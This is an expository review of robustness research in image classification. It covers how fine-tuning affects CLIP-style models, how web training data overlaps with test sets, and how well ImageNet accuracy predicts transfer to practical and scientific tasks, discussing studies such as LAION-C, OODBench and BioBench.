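The problem persists in larger and newer models. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet in turn, such as ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, tested them on the other seven, and averaged the change in accuracy. The models included the more recent image-text models SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

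| Model | Plain fine-tuning | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | −21.3 points | −4.3 points |
| SigLIP 2 | −25.7 points | −7.3 points |
| CLIP trained by OpenAI | −31.2 points | −14.4 points |
| CLIP trained on 2 billion LAION images | −37.4 points | −23.2 points |

Among CLIP models of one smaller size, the loss grew with more pretraining data, from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION images to 33.0 with 2 billion. The largest datasets also did not produce the best model after fine-tuning. Among the mid-sized CLIP models, the one trained on 2 billion images was 3.3 points ahead of the one trained on 400 million before fine-tuning and 2.9 points behind it afterward.

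These losses are much larger than those in the original CLIP experiment, partly because the fine-tuning sets are small. Hwang and colleagues found that using fewer ImageNet training images made the losses larger. The training settings matter even more. For a model pretrained on 2 billion LAION images and then trained on ImageNet, a different optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001 reduced the loss from 38.1 points to 4.8. The models pretrained on the two largest web collections were still the least robust of their size, but careful fine-tuning can avoid losses as large as the headline figures.

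*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains, including infographics and quick drawings. Full fine-tuning had the highest out-of-distribution robustness, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. Because this comparison ranks ways of adapting a model against each other, it does not contradict the finding that adapted models can do worse than the zero-shot model they came from. But changing fewer weights is not always safer. A linear probe cannot change the model's features, which limits it if those features suit the new images poorly.

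Most newer remedies, like WiSE-FT, try to keep the model close to its starting point. One common approach penalises the model for departing from a "teacher", a running average of the model's earlier versions. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual average favours recent versions, so towards the end of training the teacher is too similar to the model to constrain it. Their teacher gives lasting weight to the earliest versions, and it improved accuracy under shift for three CLIP architectures. Their proof covers only a simplified, linear version of the networks.

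Progress on the standard tests since WiSE-FT has been modest. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) restricts how fine-tuning can change the model's features and reaches 82.9% on ImageNet with a mid-sized CLIP model. Its average accuracy under distribution shift is the highest of the methods it compares, but only 0.2 points above that of WiSE-FT.

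Another option is to adapt the model while it is in use, without any labels. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 such methods on a mid-sized CLIP model. Before adaptation, the model scored 66.7% on ImageNet and averaged 57.2% on four natural shifts. The method that did best on those shifts creates altered copies of each test image, keeps the ones on which the model is most confident, and adjusts the text features of the classes to make the combined prediction more certain. It raised ImageNet accuracy to 70.3% and the average on the natural shifts to 63.0%. Artificial corruptions remained much harder: accuracy averaged 25.5% before adaptation and 30.9% with the best method.

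## When a test set is really out of distribution

ImageNet-Sketch was clearly out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, but the web contains many drawings. A good score is therefore much weaker evidence of how well a web-trained model handles unfamiliar pictures. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to the make-up of its training data, but they did not establish how much of that data resembled the test sets.

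Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. In sample contamination, the training data contain the test images or near copies of them. In domain contamination, they contain other images of the same kind or style. If a test set includes a pencil sketch of a beagle, a copy of that sketch in the training data is sample contamination, and a different pencil sketch is domain contamination. Researchers can search for copies fairly easily, but to find every image of a style they first have to decide which images count as that style.

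### Copies of test images

In 2021, CLIP's developers checked 35 datasets for test images that also appeared in CLIP's training data. For each dataset, they ran a duplicate detector, inspected the matches by hand, and split the test images into an overlapping part and a clean part. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%. Nine datasets had no detected overlap, including ObjectNet, whose photographs are newer than CLIP's training data.

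Such small overlaps can hardly change a score. If a share $o$ of the test images overlaps with the training data, then

$$acc_{all} - acc_{clean} = o \cdot (acc_{overlap} - acc_{clean})$$

When 2.2% of a test set's images also appear in the training data, even a 20-point advantage on those images would raise overall accuracy by only 0.44 points. Overall accuracy rarely changed by more than 0.1 points. The largest increase was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a bird-species dataset with an overlap of 12.1%, which implies that CLIP was about five points more accurate on the copied images. Country211, a test of recognizing the country where a photograph was taken, had an overlap of 21.5% but gained only 0.2 points. The text that accompanied the copied photographs often didn't mention the location.

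The detector may have missed copies among 400 million images, and the overlapping images may be easier or harder than the rest for other reasons. In one video dataset, many of the "copies" were black frames between scenes, on which accuracy was about 20 points lower. The check also doesn't retrain the model without the copies, so if a copied sketch helped CLIP to recognise other sketches, that benefit remains when the copy is removed from the test set.

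Measuring that effect requires retraining. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. They measured how similar two images are by comparing their features in an existing CLIP model. A test image's similarity to its closest training image predicted accuracy well. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a copy. LAION contained near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contained near copies of only 0.04%.

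They used ImageNet to decide how much to remove. For each test image $t_i$, let $s_i$ be its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image. They deleted every LAION image $x$ with

$$s(x, t_i) > s_i$$

After this pruning, no test image had a closer match in CLIP's training data than in ImageNet. The researchers then trained new CLIP models from scratch on the pruned data.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
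|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ordinary ImageNet model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP led by about 36 points. The closest images accounted for only about 5 of those points.

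Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not claim to have measured CLIP on truly unfamiliar images. Their pruning removed sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the training data. Removing all sketches would have required a program to recognise them, and they doubted that anyone could define the style clearly enough. It was unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as a sketch.

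### A training set without drawings

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) classified pictures by texture. A picture counts as natural if it preserves fine texture, as photographs and high-quality computer renderings do. It counts as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Collages, pictures that are mainly text, and borderline cases go into an "ambiguous" group. The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test-set images by this rule, then used 13,000 of the LAION images to train classifiers to recognise a picture's domain.

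Letting a drawing into the natural set is a worse mistake than losing a photograph. An image was therefore accepted as natural only when the classifier was very confident, with a threshold at which 98% of the accepted validation images were natural. At this threshold, the classifier found only 44% of the natural images in a separate sample. But LAION is so large that 57 million natural images remained, and a similar filter produced 16 million renditions.

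The test sets also needed cleaning. At least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R, and in several parts of DomainNet, were from the wrong domain. DomainNet contains images of 345 classes of objects in six styles. The team removed the misplaced images and trained a small CLIP model from scratch on each of several training sets of 57 million images.

| Training set | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
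|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained only on natural images recognised photographs slightly better than the others, so its low score on renditions isn't because it's a worse model overall. Training set size can't explain the difference either. The two models trained on mixes of only natural images and renditions were as accurate as the one trained on random LAION images, so the many ambiguous pictures in LAION weren't necessary for that accuracy.

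On the photographic test sets ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the CLIP model trained on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION data. On renditions, its effective robustness was much lower. Domain contamination may still help with the photographic test sets, since the web also contains pictures of household objects in odd positions, and this experiment did not remove such pictures.

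Without drawings in the training data, most of CLIP's advantage on them disappears. But photographs do teach a model something useful about drawings. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance when there are hundreds of possible classes, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the more natural images a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Their conclusion that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is therefore too strong, even for drawings.

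This is less certain for much larger models, because the experiments used one small architecture and at most 57 million images. However, on most rendition test sets, the natural-only model's accuracy stayed near 0.4 times that of a model trained on random LAION images, whether the training sets had 4 million images or 57 million.

This 2024 result is compatible with the 2023 pruning experiment, which left many drawings in the training set. Using its domain classifiers, the team found that at least 6.4% of the images in the pruned set, or around 11 million, were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. Together, the two experiments show that CLIP needs some drawings in its training data, but mostly doesn't need ones that closely resemble the test drawings.

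### How much other styles help

A model might also learn to recognise sketches by training on paintings and clip art. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on captioned photographs, added images in selected styles from DomainNet, and tested every model on the same set of sketches.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
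|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes not in the test images | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The other styles closed about two-fifths of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes. Variety therefore helps on its own, as Fang and colleagues had suggested, but less than training on the style itself. The benefit also depends on the style, since none of the mixtures worked for Quickdraw, a set of very rough doodles.

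Adding sketches of some classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of a limited set of classes, the model can learn to choose among only those classes for any sketch. They tested this by adding sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. This helps explain why CLIP lost so little in the 2023 experiment, where sketches of many other kinds of objects remained in the training data.

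### Test domains that leak through pretrained weights

Contamination can also affect benchmarks such as DomainBed, which hold out one domain during training. Researchers usually start with a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. If the held-out domain also consists of photographs, the network has already trained on that kind of image, and the domain was held out only from the last stage of training.

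In 2024, Yu, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* by comparing linear probes, which leave the ImageNet features unchanged, with full fine-tuning. If success depended mainly on what a model learns from the training domains, fine-tuning should perform better.

They also measured how far each test domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It summarises the features of each image collection by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together, and then computes

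$$FID = \lVert\mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Identical summaries give a distance of zero. The results below include OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles.

| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
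| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| PACS, photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

When the test domain resembles ImageNet, keeping the pretrained features unchanged works at least as well as adapting them. A new algorithm could therefore do well on such a domain by preserving those features, without learning anything general from the training domains.

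Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from a network that learned from images without labels (self-supervised pretraining). When they used self-supervised pretraining, linear probes no longer beat fine-tuning. On OfficeHome, for example, one such network averaged 43.4% with a linear probe and 57.3% with fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence that the leak is gone than it looks, because features learned without labels tend to suit a linear classifier less well. The probe would probably have done worse relative to fine-tuning even if there had never been a leak.

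Researchers can also leak information by choosing a model's settings based on its score on the hidden domain. To limit this, Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that suit all of them. In one experiment, the advantage gained by choosing settings this way fell from 0.49 points with one test domain to 0.10 with three. In another, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.53.

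### Distortions that should be rare on the web

Retraining a large model for every test is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when the training data are secret. The alternative is to make test images that no training set is likely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LAION-C*, a replacement for ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur they consider too common on the web to be unfamiliar.

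LAION-C has six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.
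- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The original photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and bottle, so that people could take the same test. The full set has more than 130,000 images, and they tested 58 vision models on it.

The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms easily turned up similar pictures. Models that had plateaued on ImageNet-C did much worse on LAION-C. LAION-C was also farther from LAION as measured by FID, at about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

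The search shows that noisy and blurred pictures are on the web, but it doesn't show that pictures like LAION-C's are missing. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres, so images with those two distortions may be rare on the web, but they are not absent. FID can't rule out such images either, because it compares summaries of whole collections, and a few thousand photomosaics among hundreds of millions of images would barely change the score.

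It is also unclear how much models benefit from seeing noisy and blurred images on the web. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists average failure rates on ImageNet-C of 22% to 29% for five large CLIP models trained on web images. A transformer of similar size trained on labelled ImageNet photographs had a rate of 21%. The labelled photographs gave that transformer an advantage, but the comparison offers no sign that web training has made ImageNet-C easy.

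### Is a hard image an unfamiliar one?

The evidence from difficulty has a more basic problem, because an image can be hard for reasons other than novelty. Blurred images are common on the web, for example, but a dog can be too blurred to recognise. At the highest strength in LAION-C, the stickers hide 92% of the object on average and the shapes hide 93%. Li and colleagues also chose distortions partly because models found them challenging, and adjusted the strengths until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance at the top level. Low scores are therefore partly a result of the design, so they aren't independent evidence of novelty.

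An easy image may also be unfamiliar. Three of the listed models scored above 90% on the luminance checkerboard. This distortion would count as familiar if judged by difficulty, but photographs with a checkerboard of light and dark squares are presumably rare on the web. The models may have generalized to a new distortion, which is the ability a robustness test is supposed to detect.

A training experiment by Li and colleagues separates the two explanations better. They fine-tuned a large transformer, already trained on two billion LAION images and then on labelled ImageNet photographs, on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions. Then they tested it again.

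| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Training on the distorted images was meant to show that they still contain enough information to be classified. The result is also the best evidence that the images were unfamiliar before, because training can fix a lack of experience but can't restore lost information. At the highest strength of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%, so nearly all of the difficulty there came from lack of training. For the strongest mosaics, it rose only from 15% to 48%, which suggests that much of the information about the object is lost.

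The experiment can't rule out that the original training data contained photomosaics, because a model trained on a few of them would also improve with thousands more. Li and colleagues add that the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that people would not use, so its accuracy is an upper limit and not a target for ordinary models.

### People and models on distorted images

Nineteen students took the same test in a dark laboratory cabin. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. After a warm-up with other distortions, each student classified 600 pictures. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on distorted photographs, but on LAION-C the best model averaged 67.5% and people averaged 47.0%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

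| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best people and the best models score similarly on the three distortions that break up the whole picture. The models' large lead comes from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models use the visible scraps of background, such as water around a boat. If so, the higher scores partly reflect a spurious correlation that the test preserves, because the backgrounds still come from ImageNet photographs. Most of the models had also trained on thousands of labelled ImageNet pictures, and the models had no time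 limit.

To see whether people and models fail on the same images, Li and colleagues used error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If each is right 60% of the time, chance alone would make them agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the images. If they agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. Most values on LAION-C were no higher than about 0.4, and Li and colleagues conclude that models and people use different strategies.

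That conclusion needs a comparison with how well people agree with one another, which LAION-C can't provide because only one person saw each image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on an older set of distorted images. It found that image-and-text models made the most consistently human-like errors, but that no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The difference in strategy between models and people therefore seems real.

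Xu and colleagues also point out that people have no fixed training set, so nobody can say which images are out-of-distribution for a person. They replace the idea with a scale of human difficulty. Each accuracy $p$ is first converted to its logit $l$, and the score of a distorted set is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{distorted} - \bar{l}_{clean}}{s_{clean}}$$

where the bars mark averages over people and $s_{clean}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures. This makes it possible to compare blur with noise at levels that people find equally hard. It also shows which pictures are useless for the comparison, since people were at chance on the most extreme group. But the score measures only how hard the pictures are for people. It can't tell whether a model has trained on anything similar.

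### When the training data are unknown

Many large models that answer questions about images have unpublished training data and no fixed list of classes. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) data no longer work for these models. They propose calling an object in an image OOD if it has little to do with the main subject or looks unusual for its kind. They reason that captions mostly describe the main subject, so models learn less about everything else.

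To find such objects, they took labelled photographs from four existing datasets, two of them from city driving, and scored every pair of image and label with CLIP and another image-and-text model, BLIP-2. A pair becomes a candidate if its score is very low or a wrong label scores higher than the right one. If both models flag the pair, it goes into the hard group. The benchmark has about 40,000 questions, each asking whether a picture contains a given object. Every object also has a question with the opposite answer, so a model that always answers yes gets 50%.

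| Model | Ordinary items | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |

The drops are large and affect common objects such as cars and people, and a driver-assistance system that misses these is dangerous whatever the cause. But the drops are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar images, because Lin and colleagues selected the pairs on which two models did badly and then found that other models did badly on them too. Hendrycks and colleagues had built ImageNet-A in much the same way. Models can do badly even on familiar kinds of images, since a distant, half-hidden car is hard to detect even for a model trained on millions of street scenes.

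For models with open training data, Lin and colleagues add a check that doesn't depend on accuracy. They searched the training data for matching pairs of images and labels, and report that the overlap was at most 5% for 49 of 50 models. This check tests for sample contamination but doesn't rule out domain contamination. For closed models, they rely on the drop in accuracy. Another of their results suggests that missing experience is not the whole problem. When they told Gemini to reason step by step, its accuracy on the hardest group rose by ten points to 73.5%, but GPT-4o and several other models did worse with the same instruction.

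Teterwak, Saito and colleagues had found a similar problem with DomainBed in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). They divided its test images by how well CLIP's image features matched its features for the correct label before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models were almost always right on the best-matched images and almost always wrong on the worst-matched ones. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in LAION predicted accuracy much less well. The paper calls the poorly matched images "out-of-pretraining", but they are the images CLIP failed to learn, whether or not it trained on similar ones. Some may have doubtful labels.

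Researchers make a more convincing case that images are unfamiliar when they establish it before looking at a model's score on them. CLIP's developers did this for MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, by searching the training data and finding almost no images that looked like MNIST's. CLIP, which reads printed text well, got only 88% of the digits right, less than a simple linear classifier trained on their raw pixels.

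Another option is to use pictures that people rarely put on the web. *ICONIC-444* (2026) presents 3.1 million industrial images and describes such images as likely to be rare or absent in public web collections. It tests whether CLIP-based methods can flag unfamiliar inputs, and concludes that they fail on specialised images outside CLIP's training data. The source of the images is a reason to call them out-of-distribution regardless of how well a model does on them, though a company could have similar images in a private training set.

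## How far ImageNet accuracy carries over to other tasks

A model that recognises beagles in both photographs and drawings may still be poor at grading eye disease or identifying plankton. Developers have often assumed that higher ImageNet accuracy means better performance on such tasks too. This assumption combines three claims. The first is that trained models with higher ImageNet accuracy have features that are more useful for other tasks. The second is that architectures (the designs of networks before any training) that do better on ImageNet also do better when trained from scratch on other images. The third is that robustness carries over, so a model that tolerates noise and blur on ImageNet also tolerates them in another task.

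### Near-perfect correlations on twelve datasets

The evidence that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy learn better features for other tasks once looked very strong. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets. These datasets covered subjects such as food, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes, and had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each.

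Some of these datasets are much harder than others, so Kornblith and colleagues converted each accuracy to its logit before averaging. They then correlated each network's average with the logit of its ImageNet accuracy.

| Use of the network | Pearson's $r$ | Spearman's $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training from scratch | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe on publicly released models | 0.37 | 0.48 |

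Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's $\rho$ measures how well the two rankings agree. Both equal 1 when the agreement is perfect.

The correlation of 0.99 comes from networks that Kornblith and colleagues retrained on ImageNet with identical settings. With the publicly released versions, the correlation was only 0.37 and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the difference to four training choices, including label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label, and dropout, which randomly switches off features during training. Together, the four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed average linear-probe accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the difference between the best and worst networks.

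The 0.37 figure applies to someone who downloads a finished model and uses its features unchanged, because released models differ in how their developers trained them. Those training choices had only minor effects when the models were fine-tuned.

Averaging over 12 datasets also raises the correlation, because the peculiarities of single datasets partly cancel out. On two of them, ImageNet training hardly helped. The best network reached 93.3% on a dataset of car models after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. On aircraft models, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet contains more car pictures than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into only 10 broad classes such as "sports car", while the car dataset has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Training on ImageNet therefore exposes a network to many cars without requiring it to distinguish them as finely as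 the new task does.

### Results on a wider set of tasks

CLIP's developers suspected that these 12 datasets favoured tasks that overlap with ImageNet. None of the 12 tests reading text, recognising facial expressions, identifying actions or working out where a photograph was taken. They therefore added 15 datasets, some of which test these abilities, and compared linear probes on 66 models.

On the original 12 datasets, the best CLIP model was 2.6 points ahead of the best earlier model, a large EfficientNet trained for ImageNet classification. On all 27 datasets, it led by 5 points and scored higher on 21 of them. One of the largest differences was 14.7 points on German traffic signs. ImageNet has a single class for all street and traffic signs, so its labels don't train a network to distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

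The wider set also reversed the order of two models unrelated to CLIP. SimCLRv2, which learned from images without labels, had a lower average score than a network trained on the labels of the full ImageNet collection across the 12 datasets, but a higher one across the 27. This reversal is better evidence than CLIP's own lead that the 12 datasets were a biased selection, because CLIP's developers chose the extra datasets, and some of them, such as those that require reading, suit a model that learned from captions.

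### Six practical datasets

All 12 of the original datasets came from the web, often from keyword searches on Flickr or Google. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets that people had collected to solve a practical problem. Four come from competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations offer prizes for the best model. The researchers fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent designs, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and extensively tuned the training settings for each.

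Over the whole range, better ImageNet models did better on the practical tasks. Most of that gain came from replacing the oldest or smallest networks. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, the relation was much weaker:

| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal | 0.17 | 0.11 |
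| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose a crop disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The slope is the number of points gained on the task for each point gained on ImageNet, with every task's measure rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A model ten points better on ImageNet would be expected to score 2.9 points higher on the protein images and 0.1 points higher on the eye images. A task can have a high correlation and a small slope. Skin cancer has the highest correlation of the six tasks, but a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of only half a point.

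A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy. Almost any decent network gets 99% of the digits in MNIST right, so a better one can hardly score higher. This probably explains the result for satellite images, where most of the models scored above 99%.

The eye-image task had room for improvement, but the network with higher ImageNet accuracy did not score higher. Entries were scored by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect grading and about 0 for chance, and penalises large grading errors more than small ones. The winning Kaggle entry, which combined several models and used extra training data, scored 0.936 on the competition's hidden test images. Fang and colleagues submitted a ResNet-50 with more training data, larger images and stronger distortions of the training images, which scored 0.896. The deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.890 with the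 same changes. Distorting the colours and geometry of the training images raised the score by about 0.03 by itself.

Fang and colleagues considered several other reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. Training sets were of similar size in both studies. The practical datasets have only 2 to 28 classes, but CIFAR-10 also has few, and when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with their own methods, they again found a strong correlation. The number of weights in a network did not predict its performance on the practical tasks either. A narrow range of ImageNet scores can't be the whole explanation, because the 16 networks in the earlier study covered an even narrower range.

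Their explanation is that web datasets resemble one another. A large enough model trained on enough web images will eventually learn what web images look like, but the web may not contain anything like a clinic's retinal scans. The practical datasets are farther from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets are, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance.

But distance from ImageNet can't explain the differences among the six datasets. The protein images look nothing like ImageNet and had the steepest slope, while the cassava leaves are ordinary colour photographs and had a slope near zero. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks help most on tasks with a lot of room for improvement. With so few datasets, it is hard to separate the effects of image source and task difficulty.

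For each practical dataset, Fang and colleagues tested whether a model's average score on the other five improved a prediction based on ImageNet accuracy. It did for every dataset except the satellite images. The practical tasks therefore have something in common that ImageNet accuracy does not measure, even though one involves leaves and another involves cells.

These flat lines differ from "accuracy on the line", the pattern Miller and colleagues found when the images changed but the classes stayed the same. Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on new photographs of the same objects, but they may be no better at a new task, even after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples.

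### Newer models and nine ecology tasks

The models in those studies mostly learned from ImageNet's labels, and few developers would now start from such a model. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 newer models, including CLIP and its successors, on nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images. The tasks include naming plants from museum specimens, recognising animal behaviour in drone videos, identifying individual beluga whales and naming plankton under a microscope. Stevens trained a linear probe for each task. Most tasks use macro-F1, a score that weights rare and common classes equally.

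ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in BioBench scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 58%. The rank correlation was 0.55 for all 46 models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens concludes that ImageNet accuracy no longer reliably predicts performance on scientific images, especially for the best models.

Part of that conclusion rests on the fall in correlation from 0.55 to 0.42, which could result simply from comparing models over a narrower range of ImageNet scores. A correlation measures how strong a trend is relative to the scatter around it. Keeping only the models with high ImageNet scores reduces the variation due to the trend, while the scatter stays the same. For example, height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

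For a straight-line relation with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the full group and $u$ is the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. Starting from 0.55, a group with 70% of the original spread would have a correlation of 0.42, even though the relation between the two scores was exactly the same.

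The real narrowing was probably greater. Stevens lists the best model from each of 11 families, and their ImageNet accuracies range from 33.9% to 88.9%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The six models above 75% have a standard deviation of about 3 points. With so little spread, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.1. The full set of 46 models may be distributed differently, and the formula applies only approximately to rank correlations. Still, narrowing alone could easily account for the whole fall in correlation.

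The numbers are also too uncertain to establish a fall. The 95% confidence interval for the better models runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which includes 0.55. Elsewhere in the paper, Stevens reports a fall from 0.82 to 0.55, which doesn't match the main figures.

Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, compared 11 models that all scored between 81.1% and 84.5% on ImageNet. They adapted the models with visual prompting, which leaves the network unchanged and learns a pattern to add to every input image, along with a layer that translates the old classes into new ones. Within this narrow range, correlations with ImageNet accuracy varied widely, from −0.23 on traffic signs and satellite images to 0.73 on food. The correlation with the average of eight datasets was 0.60. With 11 models, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.6 or below −0.6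 to be statistically significant, so most of these values are compatible with no relation.

The ranking also depended on the adaptation method. On a dataset of textures, a standard vision transformer was the worst of six models with visual prompting but the second best with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights inside the network. A claim that one model "transfers better" than another is therefore incomplete unless it names the method.

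The statistical objection applies to the claim that ImageNet has become a worse guide as models have improved. But for someone choosing between today's strong models, which all lie within the narrow range, the relevant correlation is still 0.42, whatever its cause.

### How often the better ImageNet model is worse

Stevens also uses the correlations to estimate how often the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy in a random pair does worse on BioBench. The estimate is about 30% for the models above 75% ImageNet accuracy and about 22% for all 46 models. Both figures come from the formula $\frac{1}{2}(1-\rho)$.

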